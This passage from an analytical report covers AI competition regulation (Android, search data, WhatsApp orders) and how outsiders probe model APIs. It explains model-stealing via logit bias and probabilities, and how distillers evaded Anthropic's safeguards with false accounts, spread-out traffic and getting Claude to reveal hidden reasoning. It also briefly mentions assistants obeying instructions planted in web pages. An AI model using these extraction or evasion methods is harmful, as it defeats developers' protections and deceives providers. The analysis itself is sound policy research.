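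Ramzanali and Rajan believe their rule would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf, but the draft does not define "similarly situated". Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join its main competitor was not in the same position as an independent one. A contract that prohibits every customer from training a competing model would probably also be lawful, since it treats them all alike. The proposal would therefore help companies that build applications much more than it would help competing developers.

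The draft covers too many companies. It has no minimum size, so a start-up with 1% of the market would have the same duties as Google, although it could not exclude rivals. It also defines a foundation model so loosely that an ordinary spam filter might qualify. The security exception is also badly drafted. It was presumably meant to let developers restrict access to prevent crime and security incidents, but read literally, it provides only that the law does not require developers to prevent them. Congress could easily correct both faults, but a developer could not safely rely on the exception to restrict a model like Mythos Preview until its wording was fixed.

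The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, commissioned a study by Thibault Schrepel, who argues against fixed rules for generative AI. Peters (2026) summarised it for the association in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous 'Taxonomy Trap'*. The study concerns the EU's Digital Markets Act rather than the Vanderbilt proposal, but some of its objections apply to both. Schrepel argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a distinct type of service, and that rules written for today's products would soon be out of date. He found no sign of customer lock-in and would rather authorities judged individual cases under ordinary competition law.

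Schrepel also objects that the Digital Markets Act would place different duties on companies competing in the same AI markets. The Vanderbilt draft avoids this by covering every provider. The changes in market share support his view that the market is still fluid, and customers also have some power. After Anthropic launched a design tool in April 2026 that competed with its partner Figma, several start-up founders began looking seriously at cheaper open models, according to Bu.

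But judging individual cases takes time. Almost nine years passed between Sun's complaint and the licence terms that finally satisfied the Commission, whereas Windsurf had five days' notice. A narrower rule could deal with this problem without regulating every price, for example by requiring large developers to give existing customers several months' notice before cutting them off, except in a security emergency. This would give a company time to move to another model, though it would not guarantee permanent access.

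### What would a fair price be?

Microsoft could give the same documents to a hundred licensees at almost no extra cost, so it could charge a flat fee of €10,000. An AI developer has to run its model for every request, so its costs rise with use. A flat fee would either lose money on heavy users or be too high for everyone else, so the price has to depend on use.

The Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company to charge for making its platform compatible with another company's product. The price should reflect the other company's needs, the actual cost of development and the platform owner's right to an appropriate benefit. These criteria suit a template, which Google has to create only once. An AI developer also has to recover its training costs and pay for computing every time a customer uses the model.

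Suppose a developer spends $2 billion on training a model, then charges $10 per million tokens (fragments of text) and spends $3 on the computing to produce them. The table shows how the amount left over depends on how much the developer sells before the model becomes obsolete. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Per million tokens | If it sells 1,000 trillion tokens | If it sells 500 trillion tokens |
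|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 | $10 |
| Computing | $3 | $3 |
| Share of training cost | $2 | $4 |
| Left over | $5 | $3 |

A regulator would have to set the price before anyone knew the final sales figure, and the developer would have good reason to predict a low one. Even with the right figure, the regulator could not tell from the accounts what the remaining $5 or $3 was for. Part of it might be a fair reward for the risk of training a model that could have failed, or for making a better model than anyone else. The rest might be strategic value, which comes from market power.

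The Commission separated these in the Microsoft case by checking which of the company's technologies were new. That would not work well for a model, because its value lies mostly in billions of numbers that nobody can divide into separate inventions. Comparing prices is more promising. Many companies host the same open-weight models and compete for customers, so their prices are a rough guide to the cost of computing. The prices of other closed models show what customers will pay when they have a choice. But this method works best when there are several similar models, in which case the developer is probably not dominant.

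A rule against discrimination would be simpler, because the regulator could start from the developer's public price list. But a single price for everyone can still exclude competitors if the developer also sells a finished product. Suppose an independent coding tool uses two million tokens per customer each month, which cost $20. The developer's own tool uses the same number, but they cost the developer only $10 if it sells 1,000 trillion tokens. The developer could sell its tool for $18 and make a profit, while the independent company would lose money at that price even if it had no other expenses. Competition lawyers call this a margin squeeze. To detect it, a regulator would need to see the developer's internal costs.

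When computing capacity is short, serving one customer may mean turning another away. According to Ramzanali and Rajan, the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had given a start-up lower priority for advanced chips in order to supply an AI developer that was its partner. Their draft would prohibit an AI developer from favouring an affiliated company in this way. But it appears to cover only the capacity used to serve customers, so a developer could still reduce service to all of them equally and use the chips to train its next model.

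## Which interfaces have regulators already opened to AI companies?

So far, regulators have opened interfaces mainly for the benefit of AI companies. In 2026 the European Commission told Google to open Android and its search data to rivals, and told Meta to let competing chatbots back onto WhatsApp. AI companies use these products to reach people or to find current information. Google and Meta also develop AI models, but the orders mostly concern their older products.

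### A duty without proof of abuse

The Commission took more than five years to decide that Microsoft had abused its dominance. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law, requires no such finding. The Commission designates platforms as gatekeepers, mainly because of their size, and a fixed list of duties then applies to them. Google has had to comply since 7 March 2024.

Article 6(7) of the DMA covers operating systems and virtual assistants. A gatekeeper must give other companies, free of charge, effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own products use. If users can activate Google's assistant, Gemini, by saying "Hey Google", they must be able to activate a rival's assistant in the same way. The rival doesn't have to show that it would fail without the feature. The gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to protect the integrity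 of its system, but it has to justify them.

The article doesn't explain what effective interoperability means for a particular feature, but the Commission can do so in a specification decision, which sets out what the gatekeeper must do. The Commission has three months from opening the proceedings to send the company its preliminary findings, and six months from opening them to adopt the final measures. In between, it publishes a draft for comment. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), the measures are binding, but the Commission does not use the procedure to examine whether the company has broken the law, and the procedure cannot lead to a fine. A company that later ignores the measures can be fined.

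The Android measures run to 32 pages, and the reasoning behind the search-data order runs to more than 300. This detail responds to a weakness of the Microsoft order, which left Microsoft to draft the terms and the Commission to object to them.

### Apple went first

In March 2025 the Commission adopted two specification decisions on iOS, the iPhone's operating system. One required Apple to open features to other companies' connected devices so that, for example, a rival's smartwatch could show the phone's notifications. The other regulated how Apple handles developers' requests for access to further features. Later that year Apple asked the General Court to annul the decisions, but such a challenge does not suspend them unless the court orders it.

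The Commission left Apple little discretion, according to passages quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the Android measures. Apple could not choose which companies would benefit, or reject any as untrustworthy merely because they were not Apple. The Commission also wrote that lawmakers had considered and rejected cybersecurity and data protection as separate justifications, leaving only integrity.

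Apple has held some features back from the EU. In 2024 it postponed the EU release of Apple Intelligence, its first large set of AI features, citing the DMA, and released it there the following spring. In June 2026 it blamed the law for delaying its new AI version of Siri, and the Commission rejected the accusation, as Agence Europe reported. A duty to share each feature from the day it launches gives a gatekeeper a reason to launch later. But Apple's account is weak evidence of how much delay was unavoidable, because only Apple knows how much work sharing would take, and it gains if the public blames the law.

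### Eleven features of Android

About 60% of European mobile users have an Android phone. Until now, Google has kept many of the functions that make an assistant useful almost entirely for Gemini. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission ordered it to open 11 features to rivals. The table is based on the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, its questions and answers on the decision (Alphabet is Google's parent company). The last column shows where Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

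| Feature | What a rival's AI service will be able to do | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press of the home button | Open over whatever is on the screen | No |
| Always-on hotword detection | Wake up at a spoken word, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised access to app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unasked, based on what the user is doing | Yes |
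| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks that other apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window, as a person would | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use AI models already installed with Android | No |
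| On-device model implementation | Run its own models on the phone under the same conditions as Google's | No |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

If someone asks a rival's assistant to order everything on a shopping list, the assistant can use screen automation to open the list in a hidden window, read it, open the supermarket's app and add each item to the basket. It also needs background execution, or the phone might stop it when the user opens another app. A rival with only some of the features could fail to complete the task.

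The entry on installed models comes closest to an order to open an AI model. Other companies can already use Gemini Nano, a small model that runs on the phone, and Google must now let them use it on the same terms, and with the same performance, as its own services. They can send the model requests, but the Commission describes no right to copy its weights. The duty exists because the model is part of Android, and it does not extend to the larger Gemini models in Google's data centres.

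Google has to provide all 11 features free of charge, including on phones from other manufacturers. It must supply complete documentation, let developers test the features before release and give them technical help. When Google adds a function to one of the features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services. Google also cannot reserve a feature for the assistant the user has chosen as the default.

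Google must have most of this ready in Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has until Android 19, or 1 August 2028, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The specification procedure took less than six months, but by the 2027 deadline users will have waited almost three and a half years since the duty began to apply.

*Keeping the Gate* notes that the April 2026 draft required Google to "create an API or open existing APIs" for wake words, whereas the final text requires only that rivals be able to enrol one. Wolters Kluwer's analysis prefers the draft, because an outsider can call an API and compare its behaviour with its documentation. The American committee tested Microsoft's documents in much the same way. A duty defined by its result also has an advantage, since Google cannot satisfy it with a useless API. The final measures also keep a general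 duty to provide "complete, accurate, and well-documented APIs" where relevant, which is close to what the Commission demanded of Microsoft.

### Who decides which assistants are safe?

Google said on appeal that the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android" (Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). It also argued that Android was already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). Apple, which competes with Google in phones but is also bound by Article 6(7), had supported the security objection in its response to the draft. It warned of accidental audio recording and of the risks of letting outside software read data and control apps (Apple, 2026).

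The danger is greater than it was with Microsoft's protocols. A badly written rival server might lose an office's files, but the office had chosen it and could replace it. An assistant that can read the screen and operate a banking app can do much more harm if it is dishonest, or if it follows instructions planted in a malicious web page.

The Commission's main safeguard is user consent. Users decide which assistants to install and what each may do. For the five features marked "Yes" in the table, Google may also set objective privacy, security and integrity standards. It must publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must start accepting applications. Each assessment may take no more than four weeks. Independent third parties, as well as Google, will be able to certify assistants.

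Google keeps some of the control that the Commission denied Apple. According to *Keeping the Gate*, Google approves the independent certifiers, appoints the body that hears appeals and can temporarily suspend an assistant on "a consistent body of evidence" of serious harm to users. One possible condition, that an assistant have "advanced reasoning capabilities", seems to have little to do with security. The five features are also among the most valuable to a competitor.

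The analysis suggests that the Commission may see AI agents as riskier than headphones and watches. That would be a good reason to require certification, but not to give Google such a large role in it. The Commission could have kept the standards and approved the certifiers itself. The choice of which features require certification is also odd if the aim is to protect privacy, since an assistant can receive live microphone audio without a certificate. For that audio, users have to rely on consent, the same conditions that apply to Google, and general data protection law.

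*Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, a working paper published by the research institute Bruegel in July 2026, was more positive about the draft, calling it a well-targeted measure that identified the access points an assistant needs. But the draft did not include the final version's certification scheme.

On 28 September 2026, Google asked the General Court to annul all or part of the Android decision. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the case as T-639/26.

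### Search data without the search engine

The second decision of 16 July is based on Article 6(11), which requires Google to share search data with competing search engines. A search engine improves by recording what people look for, which results they see and which they click. Google has had more than 90% of the European market for decades, so nobody else has comparable records. Chatbots also need search, because a model's training data soon goes out of date. They look up current web pages and base their answers on them, which developers call grounding.

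Google had offered a dataset since March 2024, but only one company had licensed it, and that company had acquired just a small sample, according to PPC Land, a trade news site that reviewed most of the Commission's reasoning. Google released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words within 13 months. This rule and a second filter removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Rivals already see plenty of common searches, so the filters removed the data they needed most. The data was also four and a half months old on average, and a full set for one quarter cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million.

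The new method has three main steps, according to the European Commission's page on the search decision, also called *Alphabet specification proceedings*:

- Google removes usernames, IP addresses, exact times and other identifying details, so that nobody can easily link one person's searches to each other;
- it deletes queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, street addresses or account numbers;
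- it makes details such as location less precise, or deletes queries, until every user is in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

Google's method depended on how many people had typed the whole query. Under the new method, a query that only one person has ever typed can stay in the data if it is short and its words are common. This makes the data much more useful, but it also makes anonymity depend more on the quality of the filters.

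Contracts are meant to deal with the remaining risk by requiring recipients to keep the data separate from other datasets and barring them from passing it on or trying to identify anyone. An independent auditor checks their safeguards before they receive the data, within six months afterward, and then every year. To qualify, a company needs at least 50,000 monthly users of its search service in the EU, and either two years in business there or more than €50 million in investment. Google can reject companies that are under EU sanctions or controlled by countries that pose serious cybersecurity or data protection risks.

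Google wanted to exclude chatbots, arguing that they were virtual assistants rather than search engines. The Commission found that the part of a chatbot that finds web pages works like any other search engine, so chatbots that search the web qualify. But they may use the data only to improve search, not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results. For example, an AI company could use the data to teach its search tool which pages satisfy people looking for "jaguar" the animal, but not to train the model that writes the answer.

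The order also lets Google keep its search algorithms and other technology secret. Rivals learn what users did with the results, but not how Google produced them. This resembles the separation between Microsoft's protocols and its code, but it is less complete because enough rankings and clicks reveal something about the system behind them. That helps explain the ban on copying results.

Google may charge for the extra cost of preparing, storing and sending the data, plus a limited return on the capital this requires. Suppose it spends €4 million on preparing the dataset and eight companies qualify at the start. Each pays €500,000 towards that cost, plus its share of the running costs. If a ninth company joins later, it pays the same €500,000, and Google recovers €4.5 million. If instead three of the first eight drop out and no one else joins, Google recovers only €2.5 million. Google may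 add a further margin only in exceptional cases, for example when the buyer is itself very large.

Google had based its earlier price on what comparable data costs, much as Microsoft's consultants had done with software licences. The Commission rejected that approach without repeating the lengthy inquiry into innovation it had carried out for Microsoft. This was easier in Google's case because Google collects the data anyway and normally recovers the cost from advertising.

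### Could someone identify the users?

Google's strongest objection is about privacy. In April 2026 it said that its security team had needed less than two hours to link queries shared under the draft rules to named users, in some cases revealing sensitive details such as pregnancy. The warning was serious, but the Commission then revised the measures and tested them with Google and outside experts. Google still calls the anonymisation insufficient and complained that the data would go to "unfamiliar companies", according to the Associated Press' *EU orders Google to share search data with rivals by 2027* (2026).

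The audits address part of this complaint because Google will not be releasing the data to the public, but they cannot undo a leak. In June Google proposed 60 days to develop a better method with an advisory panel, followed by 30 days of independent testing. The Commission refused because the DMA allows no extension of the six-month deadline. However, the Commission will review the measures every two years and can reopen the decision if the facts change materially. A short deadline prevents delays like Sun's, but it is less suitable for testing a privacy method because a mistake may be permanent.

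According to PPC Land, Google contacted more than 60 outside parties during the consultation, and at least 30 of them then made submissions or approached the Commission, mostly with similar views. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents to take part. The privacy argument may still be right, but the number of people who repeated it is a poor guide to its strength.

Google must start sharing the data in January 2027. In late September 2026 it took the Commission to court and asked the court to suspend the order while the case is pending, as The News International reported in *Google challenges EU ruling* (2026).

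### WhatsApp and the price of access

The Commission is investigating Meta's conduct on WhatsApp under Article 102, the general ban on abusing a dominant position, rather than under the DMA. WhatsApp has an API that lets businesses exchange messages with their customers, and AI companies used it to offer assistants such as ChatGPT and Luzia inside WhatsApp. In October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose assistants other than its own, and the ban took full effect on 15 January 2026. In March Meta let rivals back in for a fee, and in May it offered them one free month, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

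On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. According to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Article 8 of Regulation 1/2003 allows the Commission to act before it finishes an investigation if a company appears at first sight to have broken competition law and there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. The Commission found that WhatsApp appeared to be dominant among consumer messaging apps in the European Economic Area, and that Meta had closed infrastructure it had developed for others and previously opened to them. This reasoning is close to that of the Android Auto judgment.

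The order lasts until the Commission decides the case or until June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said the Commission had last used its power to impose interim measures in 2019. She said Meta had only to return to its earlier practice, so it did not need to build anything new. That allowed the Commission to act quickly, whereas nobody could have produced Microsoft's missing specifications in five days.

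Meta accused the Commission of letting "some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it. Ribera answered that the fee was too high for competitors to sustain. Chan (2026) reports both statements in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. Meta also argued that AI companies did not need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified the ban. The Commission rejected both arguments, as MLex summarises in *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

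The complaint about free-riding is reasonable. Microsoft could charge for its documents, and the Android Auto judgment allows a dominant company to ask for appropriate payment. A fee that covered WhatsApp's costs would not necessarily shut anyone out. But it took years to find an acceptable price for Microsoft's protocols, and a small AI company might not survive a similar dispute. Free access is easier to defend as an emergency measure than as a permanent rule, so a term as long as three years is harder to justify.

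Meta appealed to the General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The court has suspended an order of this kind before, after the Commission ordered IMS Health in 2001 to license its map of Germany while an investigation continued.

### The American search remedy

In *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in search, mainly by paying phone and browser companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some data from its search index and some records of how users interact with results with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. The order covers less data than the government wanted and leaves out advertising data. As in the American Microsoft case, a technical committee helps oversee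 compliance.

Google appealed in January 2026 and asked for a pause in the data sharing. The government filed its own appeal soon afterwards. After the European decision that July, Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* still described American courts as working on such remedies.

### How the orders compare with Microsoft's

| Order | What the owner opens | To whom | Price | Who checks |
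|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2004 | Protocol specifications | Makers of work group server systems | Reasonable; €10,000 from October 2007 | Commission, with outside experts |
| Apple, 2025 | iPhone features | Makers of devices and apps | Free | Commission |
| Android, 2026 | 11 features and their documentation | AI services, some after certification | Free | Commission; Google and independent certifiers check the AI services |
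| EU search data, 2026 | Anonymised records of searches | Search engines, including chatbots that search | Extra cost plus a limited return | Commission; independent auditors check recipients |
| WhatsApp, 2026 | Business messaging API | General-purpose AI assistants | Free | Commission |
| US search data, 2025 | Part of the index and some user data | Qualified competitors | Cost of supply | Court and plaintiffs, with a technical committee |

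None of these orders requires the owner to hand over its source code or the weights of its main AI models. Microsoft's licensees received documents, but an assistant on Android or WhatsApp depends every day on a system that a competitor runs. The Commission therefore has to supervise the owner's conduct for as long as access lasts, whereas with Microsoft it could concentrate on whether the documents were good enough.

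That supervision still relies heavily on the owner. Google has to report regularly on its Android work for two years, but *Keeping the Gate* notes that only the final report on each feature automatically gets a public version. The draft would have required public versions of the others too, which would have helped rivals spot problems early. In the search case, the Commission asked Google for a one-week sample of Irish data in March 2025 and received it in July. It found inconsistencies and received a replacement in September. The DMA allows the Commission to appoint outside experts and auditors to help it monitor a gatekeeper. They have a firmer legal basis than the Microsoft trustee had, but they can still work only with the information they obtain.

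The recipients also face much closer checks than Microsoft's licensees did. Samba's developers signed a confidentiality agreement and could then publish the code they wrote. A search company must pass an annual audit, because a leak would harm the people who typed the queries, not just Google.

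## What does an API reveal about the model behind it?

The orders to Microsoft and Google opened interfaces but let the companies withhold the technology behind them. An AI developer that sells access through an API also relies on keeping the two separate, but the API only partly hides the model. By sending requests and studying the answers, outsiders have worked out facts about a model's architecture (its internal design and size), recovered a small part of its weights and trained other models to imitate its abilities. Imitation does developers by far the most harm. The leaks of architecture and weights did them little harm but led them to restrict what their APIs return, which also affects auditors.

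### Why a model's scores reveal its size

A language model writes one token at a time. Before each one, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely to appear next. The model calculates these scores from an internal vector, a much shorter list of numbers that represents the text so far. The last layer of weights computes each score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, so the scores are a linear function of the vector.

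Suppose the internal vector has only two numbers, a and b, and the vocabulary has four tokens, whose scores are a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Three prompts might give:

- a = 3 and b = 1, with scores of 3, 1, 4 and 5;
- a = 1 and b = 2, with scores of 1, 2, 3 and 0;
- a = 4 and b = 3, with scores of 4, 3, 7 and 5.

The last list is the sum of the other two. Any other prompt would also produce a combination of those two lists, so an outsider who sees only the scores can tell that each list comes from two numbers.

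Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this principle to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. If a model has an internal vector of 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the first 8,192 full lists of scores will normally be independent. Every later list is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists reveals the vector's length.

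An outsider can also recover the last layer from the same lists, up to a linear transformation. In the small example, the outsider could not tell whether the model uses a and b or a + b and a − b, because either pair gives the same scores if the weights are adjusted to match. The recovered layer therefore differs from the real one by an unknown but consistent conversion.

The last layer has one weight for each combination of a token and a number in the vector. That is 8,192 × 128,000, or about 1.05 billion weights, which is 1.5% of the weights in a 70-billion-weight model. This method does not recover the other 98.5%, because they are in earlier layers, whose calculations are not linear.

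### What researchers recovered in 2024

No commercial API known to Carlini and colleagues returned full lists of scores. But some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and had a setting, called logit bias, that let customers raise or lower the score of any token. Together, these two features were enough to reconstruct the full lists.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of two of its older models, ada and babbage, for about $4 and $12. They also found the length of the internal vector in two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that the lengths were exactly right and asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers did not try to extract the last layer of these versions, which would have cost an estimated $2,000 to $8,000.

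Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) also discovered this weakness at about the same time. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, they estimated the length for GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 4,096. They measured between 4,600 and 4,650, but errors in the data can only raise the result, and designers usually choose a power of two. Most known models with that length have around 7 billion weights, so the researchers guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used a similar number for each token. This guess was much less certain, because some models have many more weights than they use at any one time.

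A competitor could do little with this information. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and Finlayson and colleagues noted that knowing the vector's length does not help a rival improve its own model. Still, OpenAI had treated the size of its models as secret, and outsiders worked out part of it for less than $1,000.

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the extraction or make it more expensive. According to Carlini and colleagues, the method costs about ten times as much if customers can't use logit bias and see probabilities in the same request. This restriction slows the extraction but doesn't prevent it. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) described OpenAI's API as still offering logit bias and the probability of the most likely token. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point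 Bias Addition* (October 2026), Chen and Gong recovered the output layer of a small model without seeing any scores. Their method also recovers only that layer, and in 2024 Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further.

### How distillation copies abilities

Distillation imitates a model's behaviour without recovering any of its weights. For example, the travel website that translates hotel reviews through an API could save 100,000 reviews with their translations and train its own smaller model on them until it translates in much the same way. The original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. The student has its own weights and may have a different architecture. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions for customers.

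A student model learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a transcript of that reasoning shows the student each step. The teacher model can also grade the student's work, and the student can train on those grades even when the teacher never writes an answer itself.

The main difference from Microsoft's protocols is that a model's API reveals some of the model's skill. When a PC requests part of a report from a server, the server returns 4,096 bytes of the customer's own file. A rival could record a million of these replies without learning how to build a faster or more secure server. When someone requests a translation from a model, the reply is a sample of the skill the developer is selling. In the Microsoft case, the court relied heavily on its finding that rivals could not use the specifications to clone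 Windows. An AI developer could truthfully say that its API offers no such assurance against cloning.

The copy is imperfect, however. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) tested students from two families of open-weight models, Qwen and Llama. After distillation, their answers were closer in meaning to the teacher's, and a program trained to tell teacher from student was less accurate, though still better than chance. Even so, a student can take customers from the teacher's developer, because people who use it for a task such as translating hotel reviews do not need its answers to be indistinguishable from the teacher's.

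### How large are the campaigns?

Most of the public figures come from Anthropic. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter described in Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported that by September it had found campaigns by seven Chinese developers since the first disclosure. The table gives the number of exchanges, each a request and its answer. The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so its figures cannot be added together.

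| Developer | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported in February 2026 | More than 150,000 |
| Moonshot | Reported in February 2026 | More than 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported in February 2026 | More than 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | More than 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | More than 23 million |

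Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It says the developers reached Claude through resellers that opened accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. It also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, showed those customers Claude's answers and kept some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests.

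The figures need some caution. Anthropic competes with these companies and supports the export controls that limit their chip supply, so it gains if governments take distillation seriously. It attributes the campaigns using internet addresses, payment methods and other account data that outsiders mostly cannot check. The number of exchanges measures how much a company collected, not how much its model learned.

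The US government supports the accusations. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint warning about Chinese distillation of American models. The warning names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies are independent of Anthropic but hardly neutral between American and Chinese companies.

The warning is also careless in places. Its list of American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, long after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of V3, but the warning's dates cannot be right. Its claim that distillation is the core of each company's strategy also fits poorly with Anthropic's February count for DeepSeek, which was tiny compared with MiniMax's,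 though DeepSeek could have collected more from other American developers, or from Claude without being noticed.

When Anthropic made its first accusations of distillation, Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. Anthropic considers distillation illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. American law had not clearly adopted that distinction, and Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. Martindale (2026) reported that China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

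It is harder to establish how well the campaigns worked. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. The student models therefore probably improved, but the experiments don't show how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude rather than from Alibaba's and Moonshot's own research. Only those two companies are in a position to find out, by training the same model with and without the collected data.

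The developers' behaviour is perhaps better evidence. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A company would not go to such trouble and risk losing its accounts unless it expected to benefit. The speed of the switch also means that a developer's lead can begin to shrink within a day of a model's release.

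The companies behind these campaigns used false accounts on services that were already open to the public, so they didn't need a legal right of access. An order to serve competitors would therefore add less risk than developers might suggest. It would add risk mainly if it stopped a developer from refusing suspicious customers, closing their accounts or limiting what they may do with the answers.

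### What the safeguards cost everyone else

The simplest protection is a contractual ban, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms against using their services to develop competing models. An established company will usually obey because it has assets and a reputation to lose, but a company that operates through thousands of false accounts has already broken the terms. The ban therefore falls most heavily on competitors that follow the rules. Audits like those for recipients of Google's search data could make the ban more effective, but they require a developer to know who its customers are.

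Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most. A university auditor or a new competitor would naturally use the same routes. The checks are a modest burden for a genuine applicant, but they prevent anonymous testing of a model. An auditor whom the developer can recognise cannot be certain of getting the same service as ordinary customers.

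Rate limits, which cap the number of requests an account can make, offer limited protection against a campaign spread across many accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, an average of fewer than 860 per account, or about one every 100 seconds. An independent coding tool with a few thousand users could easily send more than that. A limit low enough to hinder the campaign would cripple the tool and slow down an auditor running a large set of tests.

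A developer could instead look for patterns across all accounts, but this means keeping and comparing records of what many customers asked. Carlini and colleagues considered such a shared record as a way to enforce limits on logit bias, but warned that it could create significant privacy risks.

Withholding scores and logit bias protects the architecture and the last layer, but both features have legitimate uses. Customers use logit bias to block unwanted words or keep answers in a fixed format. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) used it to improve models' results on mathematical and reasoning tests without changing their weights, at much lower cost than conventional fine-tuning. Without logit bias, a company that builds on a rival's model and cannot retrain it loses a cheap way to adapt it. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing logit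 bias with a list of forbidden tokens, which could preserve some of these benefits.

Auditors lose a way of checking which model they are testing. The set of score lists a model can produce works as a signature, because even small changes to the weights alter it. Finlayson and colleagues showed how an outsider could use this to detect changes that a provider had not announced:

- if neither the scores nor the signature changes, the provider has probably left the model alone;
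- if the scores change but the signature does not, the provider may have changed its hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model;
- if the signature changes too, the provider has changed the last layer, probably by retraining the whole model.

An auditor could also discover that a provider was running someone else's model under its own name, as Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly did with Claude. Finlayson and colleagues saw the leak as a feature and thought its benefits outweighed the harm to developers. That seems right for the last layer, which is worth little to a competitor. It is less clear for the scores, because a student model can learn from them as well as from the finished text.

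Hiding a model's reasoning is a direct defence against distillation. Claude's API returns a reference to the full reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and the customer's software can send that reference back when the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek got round this by getting Claude to turn the references back into text. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for competitors that build on the model to find out why it made a mistake. It hinders auditors more, because the reasoning is one of the internal signals that may show how a model came to behave badly.

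Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, published in October 2026, says early evidence suggests that new methods cut the amount of data collected by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the measure as the number of reasoning tokens extracted. This would be a large improvement, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. Martindale points out that developers can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model. Checks on the buyer's own account can't prevent this, because the buyer doesn't need an account.

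The new methods include classifiers, programs that look for suspicious requests. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), they produce fewer than 0.1% false positives, but a customer may have to pay for a legitimate request that they block. If the figure refers to legitimate requests, a company that sends a million could have up to 1,000 blocked. Anthropic says distillation typically involves a huge volume of repetitive prompts, concentrated on a few valuable abilities. A thorough test of a model's coding or reasoning looks much the same, so auditors probably face a higher risk of being blocked than the average customer.

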